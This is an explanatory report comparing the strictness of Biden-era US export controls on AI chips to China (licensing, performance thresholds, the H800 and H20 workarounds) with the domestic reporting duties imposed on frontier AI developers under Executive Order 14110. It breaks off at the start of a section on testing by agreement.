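# Foreign chip bans and domestic AI reporting under the Biden administration: the gap in strictness

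## What is being compared, and how can strictness be measured?

Between October 2022 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration built two sets of federal rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The first governed the sale of advanced computer chips to China and a few other countries. American companies needed the government's permission to ship these chips there, and the government had announced that it would usually refuse. The second required companies in the United States that train the largest AI models to tell the government what they were building and how they protected it. Officials also invited these companies to submit models for testing, but the second set of rules did not let officials forbid a company to train a model.

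The stringency gap is the difference in legal strictness between these two sets of rules. The strongest version of the claim is that before 2025 Washington already restricted its rivals' access to AI chips by law, while it sought mainly information and voluntary cooperation from its own developers. The timing matters as much as the content, because if the gap existed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration inherited it, and the open question is what he then did with it.

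Export rules keep chips from Chinese buyers mostly by restricting American sellers. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, earned 21 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 13 percent in 2024, according to the news magazine The Wire China. The gap in strictness is therefore between the rules for two activities, sending chips to a rival and building models at home, and American companies have legal duties in both.

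The strictness of the chip bans and the domestic reporting rules can be compared by asking the same questions about each: what a company may do without permission, who can stop it, and what happens if it disobeys. States commonly police their borders more tightly than their own industries. That may well help to explain the gap, but it doesn't make the two sets of rules too different to compare.

### Chips, training runs and licences

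The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a chip as generally smaller than a postage stamp and containing billions of components that store, move and process data. An AI chip is designed to do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Nvidia's flagship AI chips when the controls began were the A100 and the H100. Data centres link thousands of such chips into clusters, and people in the field call the processing power they supply "compute".

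An AI model's output depends partly on its weights, a very large set of numbers. In a training run, a developer passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from what was wanted, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers.

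Biden set the main reporting threshold for a model at 10^26 operations. He set another threshold, for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. The first figure is a total and the second a speed, and dividing one by the other gives a feel for the scale:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

A cluster just at the second threshold would therefore take eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to train a model that reached the first, or about five weeks at a third of that speed.

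The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administered both sets of rules. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), which prepares briefings for Congress, BIS controls exports of "dual-use" technology, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, and chairs a process in which the Departments of Defense, State and Energy also take part. BIS works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of controlled technologies and set the licensing policy for particular destinations, uses and users. An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. BIS also has a less well-known job, surveying American industries for defence planners, and it collected the reports from AI developers as part of that work.

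The chip bans and the AI reporting requirement rest on different statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) directs the President to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items under American jurisdiction. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), in the section titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the President to obtain information and require reports from any person, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

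### "Bans" and "voluntary reporting"

Journalists and officials often call the chip rules a ban. What BIS did in October 2022 was to add high-performance chips to its control list, require a licence to send them to China, and announce that it would review most applications under a presumption of denial, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets out. Under that presumption BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows why it should succeed. Later controls worked the same way. When BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* put the word "prohibition" in quotation marks and identified the licence requirement and the presumption of denial as its true mechanism. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International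 Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

Commercially, the result could look much like a ban. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises of the 2022 rules was that the United States would not be selling AI chips to China at all. Legally, though, sales were still possible with a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* counts some advanced chips among the parts of the supply chain still open to China through licensing. A licensing system also lets a government relax controls without repealing them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the licence requirement for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and changed only its review policy, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that met certain conditions. People who had called the earlier policy a ban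 would naturally say that it had ended, even though exporters still needed a licence.

The term "voluntary reporting", by contrast, makes the domestic rules sound softer than they were. Under Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The companies had to report their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Anyone with a computing cluster above the threshold had to report its existence, location and power.

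The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on the order by issuing a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed making the survey a quarterly obligation, which its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called a "new mandatory reporting requirement". Testing, however, was voluntary. The order's reporting section required companies to hand over test results but not to run the tests, and a developer could decline to give its model to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government had created in 2023 to test models.

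### The main dates

The timeline draws on the official texts above and on four later accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gives the date of the 2023 extension of the chip controls, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* covers the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates when Biden's order was signed and revoked, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date of Trump's order on the most advanced models.

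- 7 October 2022: BIS announces its first export controls on AI chips for China.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 17 November 2023: BIS extends the chip licence requirement to foreign offices and subsidiaries of companies based in China and certain other countries.
- 26 January 2024: BIS sends AI developers a mandatory survey.
- 11 September 2024: BIS publishes its proposed rule on quarterly reporting.
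- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: BIS publishes its new review policy for H200-class chips.
- 2 June 2026: Trump issues Executive Order 14409 on frontier AI models.

### Six tests of strictness

This report measures strictness with six separate tests because a rule can be strict in one way and lenient in another. For example, it can carry prison sentences but apply to almost nobody, or bind a whole industry but be revoked by the next president. Combining the results into one score would require weights that nobody has a good basis for choosing, so the report judges the size of the gap by the pattern across all six.

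The first thing to compare is the default rule, because it determines what a company may do before any official has reviewed its case. In 2023, a seller could not ship an H100 to a buyer in Beijing until BIS granted a licence, whereas a developer in California planning a training run of 10^26 operations could begin without approval, provided that it reported the run. Licensing policies also vary in strictness. An applicant has a much better chance under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial, although both prohibit the activity until a licence is granted.

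Another measure of strictness is whether the government can stop an activity. Suppose a developer's own tests showed in 2024 that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Executive Order 14110 entitled the government to learn of that result. BIS's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have added follow-up questions, with 30 days to answer them. Neither the order nor the proposed rule gave BIS the authority to halt the training run because of what it learned. The government could ask a court to enforce the DPA against a company that stayed silent, but the court would be enforcing only the duty to answer. By contrast, BIS could deny an export application because of the same sort of risk.

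The third test, the size at which a rule applies, is easy to get wrong because the export and domestic rules use different units. The export rules rate an individual chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The domestic thresholds apply to an entire training run or an entire cluster, so a TPP of 16,000 can't be meaningfully compared with the domestic threshold of 10^26. It is more useful to compare how much real activity lies above each threshold. For the domestic rules, BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and it wrote that the 10^26 threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". A threshold set that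 high covers little at first but more as models grow, unless the government raises it.

Penalties are the simplest to compare, at least on paper. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Wilfully withholding a report that the DPA requires carries at most a $10,000 fine, one year in prison, or both. The maximum fine for export violations is therefore a hundred times larger, and the maximum sentence twenty times longer. Large companies may fear the administrative penalties for export violations more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page lists a fine, as of January 2025, of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS could also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from any transaction under the EAR and bars others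 from joining it in one.

Legal durability is how hard a rule is for a later government to undo, which depends on the rule's legal form. A final rule binds companies until the agency amends it. An executive order binds agencies until a president revokes it, which takes only a signature. A proposed rule binds nobody yet, and a company's promise lasts only as long as the company wishes. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the quarterly reporting duty as a proposal that BIS had not finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked the executive order on which the proposal rested. By contrast, BIS issued the October 2022 chip controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it, so they were in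 force within two weeks of their announcement. An agency can still change a policy set by a final rule, and BIS used one in 2026 to relax the treatment of H200-class chips.

The last test is enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks whether exported goods are where the seller said they would be, and in October 2022 it tightened the consequences when a foreign government prevents a check. According to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), if the host government's inaction has blocked a check for 60 days, BIS puts the buyer on its Unverified List, and a further 60-day process can move the buyer to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Chips still got past the controls despite this serious procedure. The Wire China reported growing evidence that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China,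 while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

Judgements on this test deserve the least confidence. Smuggling is hidden, so estimates of how many banned chips get through are rough. There is even less evidence on domestic reporting, because the DPA generally bars the government from disclosing what companies report in confidence, and outsiders cannot check how fully the developers answered the 2024 survey.

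## What did the chip export rules forbid?

The chip controls began as private letters to two companies. By January 2025 they had grown into rules covering AI chips, memory, factory equipment and the work of American engineers. Most new rounds closed a gap left by the previous one.

### The letters of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that, with immediate effect, it needed a licence to send its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* quotes Nvidia's securities filing about this. The requirement also covered servers containing these chips and any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's American rival AMD could no longer ship its MI250 to China but believed that its MI100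 was unaffected, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022).

Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced Nvidia's letter to section 744.21 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence from a single company when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military users in China, Russia or four other countries. BIS rarely used this power. It is quick, because BIS need not publish a rule first, but a letter binds only the company that receives it. One exporter pointed out to BIS that the computer makers who build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers had received no such letters. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022), BIS's assistant secretary for export administration, declined to comment on specific letters. She confirmed that 21 October 2022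 would be the last day to ship such computers to China without a licence under the new published rule.

McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that Nvidia had warned it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Officials soon eased the restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes a later filing in which Nvidia said the government had authorised the exports it needed to continue developing the H100. The government also let Nvidia support American customers of the A100 until March 2023 and handle orders through its Hong Kong facility.

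### The rule of 7 October 2022

Six weeks after the letters, BIS published a rule that bound every exporter. It created a category on the control list, 3A090, for advanced chips, and another, 4A090, for computers containing them. A chip belonged in 3A090 only if it met two conditions together:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, not counting its connections to memory; and
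- it had a total processing performance (TPP), as BIS named the measure a year later, of 4,800 or more.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation. This puts coarse and precise arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can typically do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in its manual or brochure.

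Nvidia advertises 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the A100 and about 989 trillion for the H100, which gives:

A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800

The A100 exceeded the performance threshold by only 4 percent, and its links ran at exactly the threshold speed of 600 gigabytes a second. BIS almost certainly set both thresholds with the A100 in mind, as it had openly targeted the chip in its August letter.

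BIS expected the new chip category to bring in about 1,600 extra licence applications a year. Kendler told exporters that, even with the presumption of denial, BIS would consider the risk of diversion to the military and whether the buyer could get the same thing from a foreign supplier.

A separate control covered supercomputers. A supplier who knew that a chip was going into a Chinese supercomputer could need a licence even if the chip was too weak to fall under 3A090. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

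### Chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them in Taiwan. Export controls limited to goods leaving American ports would therefore not cover most of the trade. BIS addressed this with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods that have never been in the United States.

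The rule has three conditions for advanced chips. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified American software or technology, or come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. Advanced chip plants rely heavily on American tools, so nearly all of them meet this condition. Second, the chip must reach the 3A090 thresholds. Third, the seller must know that the chip, or a device containing it, is going to China. If all three hold, a company in Taiwan needs a US licence to sell the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, just as a company in Texas would.

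BIS wrote a similar rule for supercomputers and a broader one for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and several national supercomputing centres. It explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology were made outside the United States, where more conventional controls did not apply.

The rule applied to Chinese designs too. A Chinese company that designs an AI chip but can't make it at home has to send the design to a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. From October 2022, if the company had used certain American software to develop the design, it needed an American licence to send it out of China. Bringing the finished chips back to China also required a licence. BIS justified this by citing Chinese-designed chips that had ended up in military programmes.

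### Chinese factories and American workers

China could also try to make the chips itself, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted supplies to China's more advanced factories. It set separate thresholds for three kinds of chip. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was the 16- and 14-nanometre generations or newer, with transistors that stand up from the surface of the chip instead of lying flat. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, it was a half-pitch (a measure of how closely the circuits sit) of 18 nanometres or less. For NAND, which keeps data when the power is off, it was 128 layers or more.

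An exporter needed a licence to supply any item covered by the EAR, however ordinary, if it knew the item was for making chips at one of these factories. BIS also added the most specialised chipmaking machines to its control list and restricted parts that would help Chinese companies build such machines themselves.

Some equipment lay outside the EAR because it was foreign-made and contained too little American technology. Americans could still have sold, installed or maintained it, so BIS required "US persons" to get a licence before shipping, helping to ship or servicing such equipment for an advanced Chinese factory. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. An American engineer working for a chipmaker in Wuhan could break US law by repairing a Dutch machine without a licence.

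The legal basis was ECRA's provision on American help with nuclear weapons, missiles and similar programmes. Earlier controls under it generally applied only when a person knew of the link to a forbidden programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made such knowledge hard to obtain, so it required a licence even when the American couldn't tell what the chips were for. This went well beyond the statute's examples and left many employees unsure whether their jobs were legal. In 2023 the bureau specified that the limits applied to people who authorised shipments, made deliveries or did servicing, and it exempted administrative and clerical work.

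Licensing policy for these factories depended on who owned them. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. For factories in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries, BIS promised case-by-case review of the level of technology, the customers and the owner's plans for complying with the rules. This distinction allowed Washington to slow the growth of China's chip industry without immediately closing plants owned by allied countries' companies, such as Samsung's memory chip factory in Xi'an.

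### The A800, the H800 and the 2023 revision

AI chips fell into 3A090 only if they had both fast computing and fast links, so a manufacturer could escape the category by slowing either one. Nvidia slowed the links and left the TPP scores unchanged. Its A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and its H800 was an H100 with links of 400 instead of 900. Nvidia could sell both in China without a licence.

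The slower links did hamper large training runs, because thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. But programmers can arrange a training run so that the chips communicate less, and a job that fits on one chip barely uses the links. So although the H800 had 44 percent of the H100's link speed, it would have been much more than 44 percent as useful for many tasks.

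The rule's design gave Chinese buyers about a year to stockpile these chips, which were nearly as good as the ones it banned. This fits poorly with the Bureau of Industry and Security's reason for acting so quickly in 2022. When companies complained about the short notice, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile components for supercomputers.

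On 17 October 2023 BIS announced a new test, which dropped link speed altogether. It introduced a second measure, performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

(Strictly, the area includes only the parts of the chip made with the newer, upright type of transistor.) The revised category had two tiers. A chip fell into the upper tier, 3A090.a, if it had:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
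- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

A chip fell into the lower tier, 3A090.b, if it had:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a performance density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a performance density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

The density test makes it harder to evade the rule by selling the same silicon in smaller pieces. If an A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, were cut into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800. But each would have the same performance density as the whole chip, 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0, and so would still be in the upper tier. Quarters, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would escape, but the buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips.

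The results for Nvidia's main chips, from the company's published specifications, are as follows.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | In 3A090 under the 2022 test? | In 3A090 under the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No, links too slow | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
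| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No, links too slow | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No, TPP too low | No |

Exporters needed a licence to ship upper-tier data-centre chips to China, and applications faced a presumption of denial. For the lower tier, BIS created a procedure called Notified Advanced Computing, under which the exporter notified BIS, waited 25 days while officials reviewed the sale, and could ship if they raised no objection. Exporters could also use this procedure for powerful chips not meant for data centres, such as those in the most expensive gaming graphics cards. 3A090 did not cover non-data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800.

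BIS also began requiring licences to export 3A090 chips to many more countries, because buyers there might pass them on to China. It adopted a presumption of approval for most of the added countries that were not under American arms embargoes, but a presumption of denial for any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer was. BIS wanted to stop Chinese cloud companies from setting up data centres abroad and training their models there. In a companion rule on chipmaking equipment, it extended licence requirements to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*.

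### Why the H20 still passed

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip of about 814 square millimetres:

TPP: 148 × 16 = 2,368, or about 2,370

performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. A chip can also fall into that tier with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2, but the H20's density is too low. Nvidia could therefore sell it to most Chinese customers without a licence or the 25-day notice.

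By TPP, it would take nearly seven H20s to match one H100, which is a severe handicap for training a large model. But when a chip runs a finished model, it has to read a large part of the model's weights to produce each new word or fragment of a word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory runs at about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. Nvidia also restored the full 900-gigabyte-a-second links, which BIS no longer measured. TPP and performance density didn't account for memory, so a chip could score poorly on both and still be very good at serving users.

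Fortune (2024) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she was looking into the specifications of Nvidia's new chips for China. When AMD tried to offer a weaker chip of its own, the administration blocked the sale. Designing chips to stay within the thresholds was thus legal but politically risky, since BIS could change a threshold or send another letter. BIS took neither step against the H20 before Biden left office.

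### Memory, equipment and foundries

On 2 December 2024, BIS extended 3A090 to cover high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made nearly all of it. A Chinese company such as Huawei could design an AI processor and might get a Chinese factory to make it, but it still needed these companies' memory to build a competitive product.

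The new threshold was a memory bandwidth density of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes a second and occupies roughly 120 square millimetres, which gives a density of nearly 7. The threshold covered every type of HBM then in production, and the foreign direct product rule extended the control to stacks made in South Korea. But the control applied only to memory sold as a separate product. A stack already built into a processor package followed the rules for the processor, so the H20 could still be exported to China with its HBM.

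In the same package, BIS controlled 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories. It also wrote two more foreign direct product rules, one for equipment and one for certain listed companies. Both made exceptions for countries with comparable controls, notably Japan and the Netherlands, where some of the world's leading makers of chipmaking machines are based. The US government was relying on these countries to police their own companies, and a stricter American rule could have led them to stop helping.

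The last of these measures, on 15 January 2025, dealt with foundries. A foundry makes chips to its customers' designs and can't easily work out a chip's TPP from the design files. A Chinese customer could understate an AI chip's performance or conceal who would use it. In late 2024, reports linked TSMC-made chips in Huawei's AI processors to orders from another Chinese design company, Sophgo. TSMC could not lawfully make such chips for Huawei without an American licence.

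BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry now had to presume that any logic chip of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer was a data-centre chip in the upper tier of 3A090, and that it needed a licence for a Chinese customer. The foundry could overcome this presumption in three ways:

- The designer was one that BIS had approved, or one that qualified for authorised status, mostly by being based in the United States or an allied country.
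- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China, and confirmed that it contained fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS had approved confirmed the same thing.

An A100 has about 54 billion transistors and an H100 about 80 billion, while phone processors generally have fewer than 30 billion. A transistor count is also much harder to fake than a performance figure, because a manufacturer can estimate it from the chip's area and transistor density. The rule made foundries rely on a number they could check, and it left them a way to make ordinary Chinese phone and car chips. Two days before this rule, BIS had announced the separate AI Diffusion Rule.

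### What Chinese buyers could still get

Even after all these rounds, much trade needed no licence. The 2022 rule had created a category for less powerful chips, 3A991.p, which began at 8 trillion operations a second. Exporters needed licences to send these chips to Iran, Syria or North Korea, but generally not to China, unless the buyer or the intended use raised a separate problem. Chinese factories could still buy much of the equipment for making the older generations of chips used in cars, appliances and industrial machinery.

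Chinese companies could also keep using the advanced chips they had bought before the 2022 controls, because BIS allowed exporters to repair lawfully exported chips and supply software updates for them. The new chip controls also didn't generally prevent Chinese engineers in the United States from working on the technology. Export law often treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, but BIS exempted these "deemed exports" from the new requirement for China. Chinese developers could also rent computing time on advanced chips in someone else's data centre abroad, because the rules covered the delivery of chips and not remote access to them.

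The thresholds applied to each chip and put no general limit on how many a customer could buy. The closest thing to such a limit was the control on supercomputers. The H20 performs about 44 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, so roughly 4,500 of them within 41,600 cubic feet would reach BIS's supercomputer threshold of 200 petaflops. On a plain reading, a supplier who knew of such a project in China needed a licence even for H20s. The requirement therefore depended on what the supplier knew and how the buyer arranged its machines. In practice, Nvidia kept selling the H20 in China in large numbers.

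## What did Washington ask of AI developers at home?

The Biden administration asked three things of American AI developers, of which only reporting was a legal duty. In July 2023 it obtained public promises from the leading companies. That October Biden ordered companies to report on their most powerful models. In August 2024 two companies agreed to let the government test their models.

### The promises of July 2023

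On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments. The commitments were not binding, according to *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' commitments. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before major releases. The tests would check whether a model could help someone develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, control physical systems or copy itself. The companies also agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff whose jobs required it, to share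 information about dangers with one another and with governments, and to reward outsiders who found flaws. They would publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. The last two commitments were to research social harms and to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

These promises left the companies a lot of discretion. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded GPT-4 and everything else then on sale. No number defined "more powerful", and no official was responsible for checking. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies had a duty to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, but none of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests.

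The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Biden created the first binding obligations three months later.

### The duty to report

In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. A company could therefore have to report before it started training a model.

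Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" mostly by qualitative criteria. The model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

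A developer can't easily tell before training whether a model will be that dangerous, so Biden added numerical thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department set its own. The main threshold was 10^26 operations to train a model, and a lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. The threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations a second, counting only machines in a single data centre connected at over 100 gigabits a second.

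Developers whose models exceeded the thresholds had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests and what they had done to reduce any dangers. They also had to describe how they protected the model weights, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.

Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to produce guidance for the tests within 270 days. Until then, companies had to report any results they had on four dangers: making it easier for non-state groups to acquire biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

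The cluster duty was simpler but reached further. It applied to individuals and organisations of every kind, whether or not they trained models themselves.

Section 4.2 also dealt with the remote access that the chip controls had left open. Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The companies would also have to stop foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers supplied the same information. This directive relied on the President's emergency economic powers, not the DPA. Even so, cloud companies would only have to report the training run, and the order did not require them to refuse the customer.

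### How large is a run of 10^26 operations?

In a large training run, an H100 might do useful work at about 40 percent of its advertised 16-bit speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, which gives:

4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 = about 3.46 × 10^21 operations per chip

10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) = about 29,000 chips

The number of chips needed depends on the assumed efficiency. A developer would need about 39,000 H100s at 30 percent of the advertised speed, or about 23,000 at 50 percent. It could also use more chips to finish sooner, and with 100,000 H100s working at 40 percent, the run would take 29 days.

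Only a very rich company could assemble such a cluster in 2023. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and on the same assumptions a developer could reach it with 29 H100s in 100 days, or with a single eight-chip server in about a year. Many university laboratories could do this. Biden presumably set this threshold lower because a small model trained on DNA or protein sequences could be dangerous in ways that a small chatbot would not be.

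### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day period ended, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

The companies had to answer, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called the exercise a "pilot survey", so BIS was probably also testing its questions before building a permanent system. By September the Commerce Department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. BIS did not publish the answers or a list of the companies that gave them, because the DPA protects such information.

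Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. A company that decided in March 2024 to train a very large model might not have received the survey, and one that had answered in February might have changed its plans by the summer.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

BIS proposed a reporting rule on 11 September 2024. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, companies would have emailed BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they were planning for the six months after each date. Each report would also have covered what the company had done in the quarter just ended.

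A company's first email could be short. BIS would then send detailed questions on the subjects covered in the order and on anything else that affected a model's safety or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to follow-up questions. After its first report, it would have to write every quarter, even with nothing new to report, until it had gone seven consecutive quarters without relevant activity.

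The proposal covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. BIS estimated that it would affect zero to 15 companies, all of which it described in the Federal Register as "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the survey to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, equal to about two and a half full-time jobs. Split equally among 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

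BIS kept the main thresholds of 10^26 and 10^20 but proposed changing the details around them.

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Mainly biological models | more than 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations a second | more than 10^20 a second, "without sparsity" |
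| Cluster links | over 100 gigabits a second | over 300 gigabits a second |
| Cluster location | a single data centre | no such condition |

The higher link speed took clusters with slower links out of the rule. Dropping the single-site condition brought others in, because a developer can spread one training run over several data centres, and the order counted each site separately. Moving the biological models to another survey probably helped keep the estimate at 15 companies or fewer, since many more organisations could reach 10^23 operations.

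The phrase "without sparsity" determined whether a company would have had to report a cluster of the size worked out above. Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic when a model contains many zeros, and manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume this. For an H100, the assumption doubles the top figure to nearly 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. By that measure, 29,000 H100s have a theoretical maximum of about 1.15 × 10^20 operations a second, which is over the cluster threshold, but without sparsity their maximum is about 5.7 × 10^19, well under it. Under the proposal, a company could therefore have trained a model above 10^26 operations on a cluster too small to report, though it would still have had to report the training run.

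BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so that no developer could halve its total by counting them as one. It defined training to include the later stages in which developers refine a model, such as learning from human feedback, so a company could not leave them out of its total.

Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed before Trump revoked the underlying order. No company was ever required to file quarterly reports, so the reporting system that operated under Biden was the survey.

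### Testing by agreement

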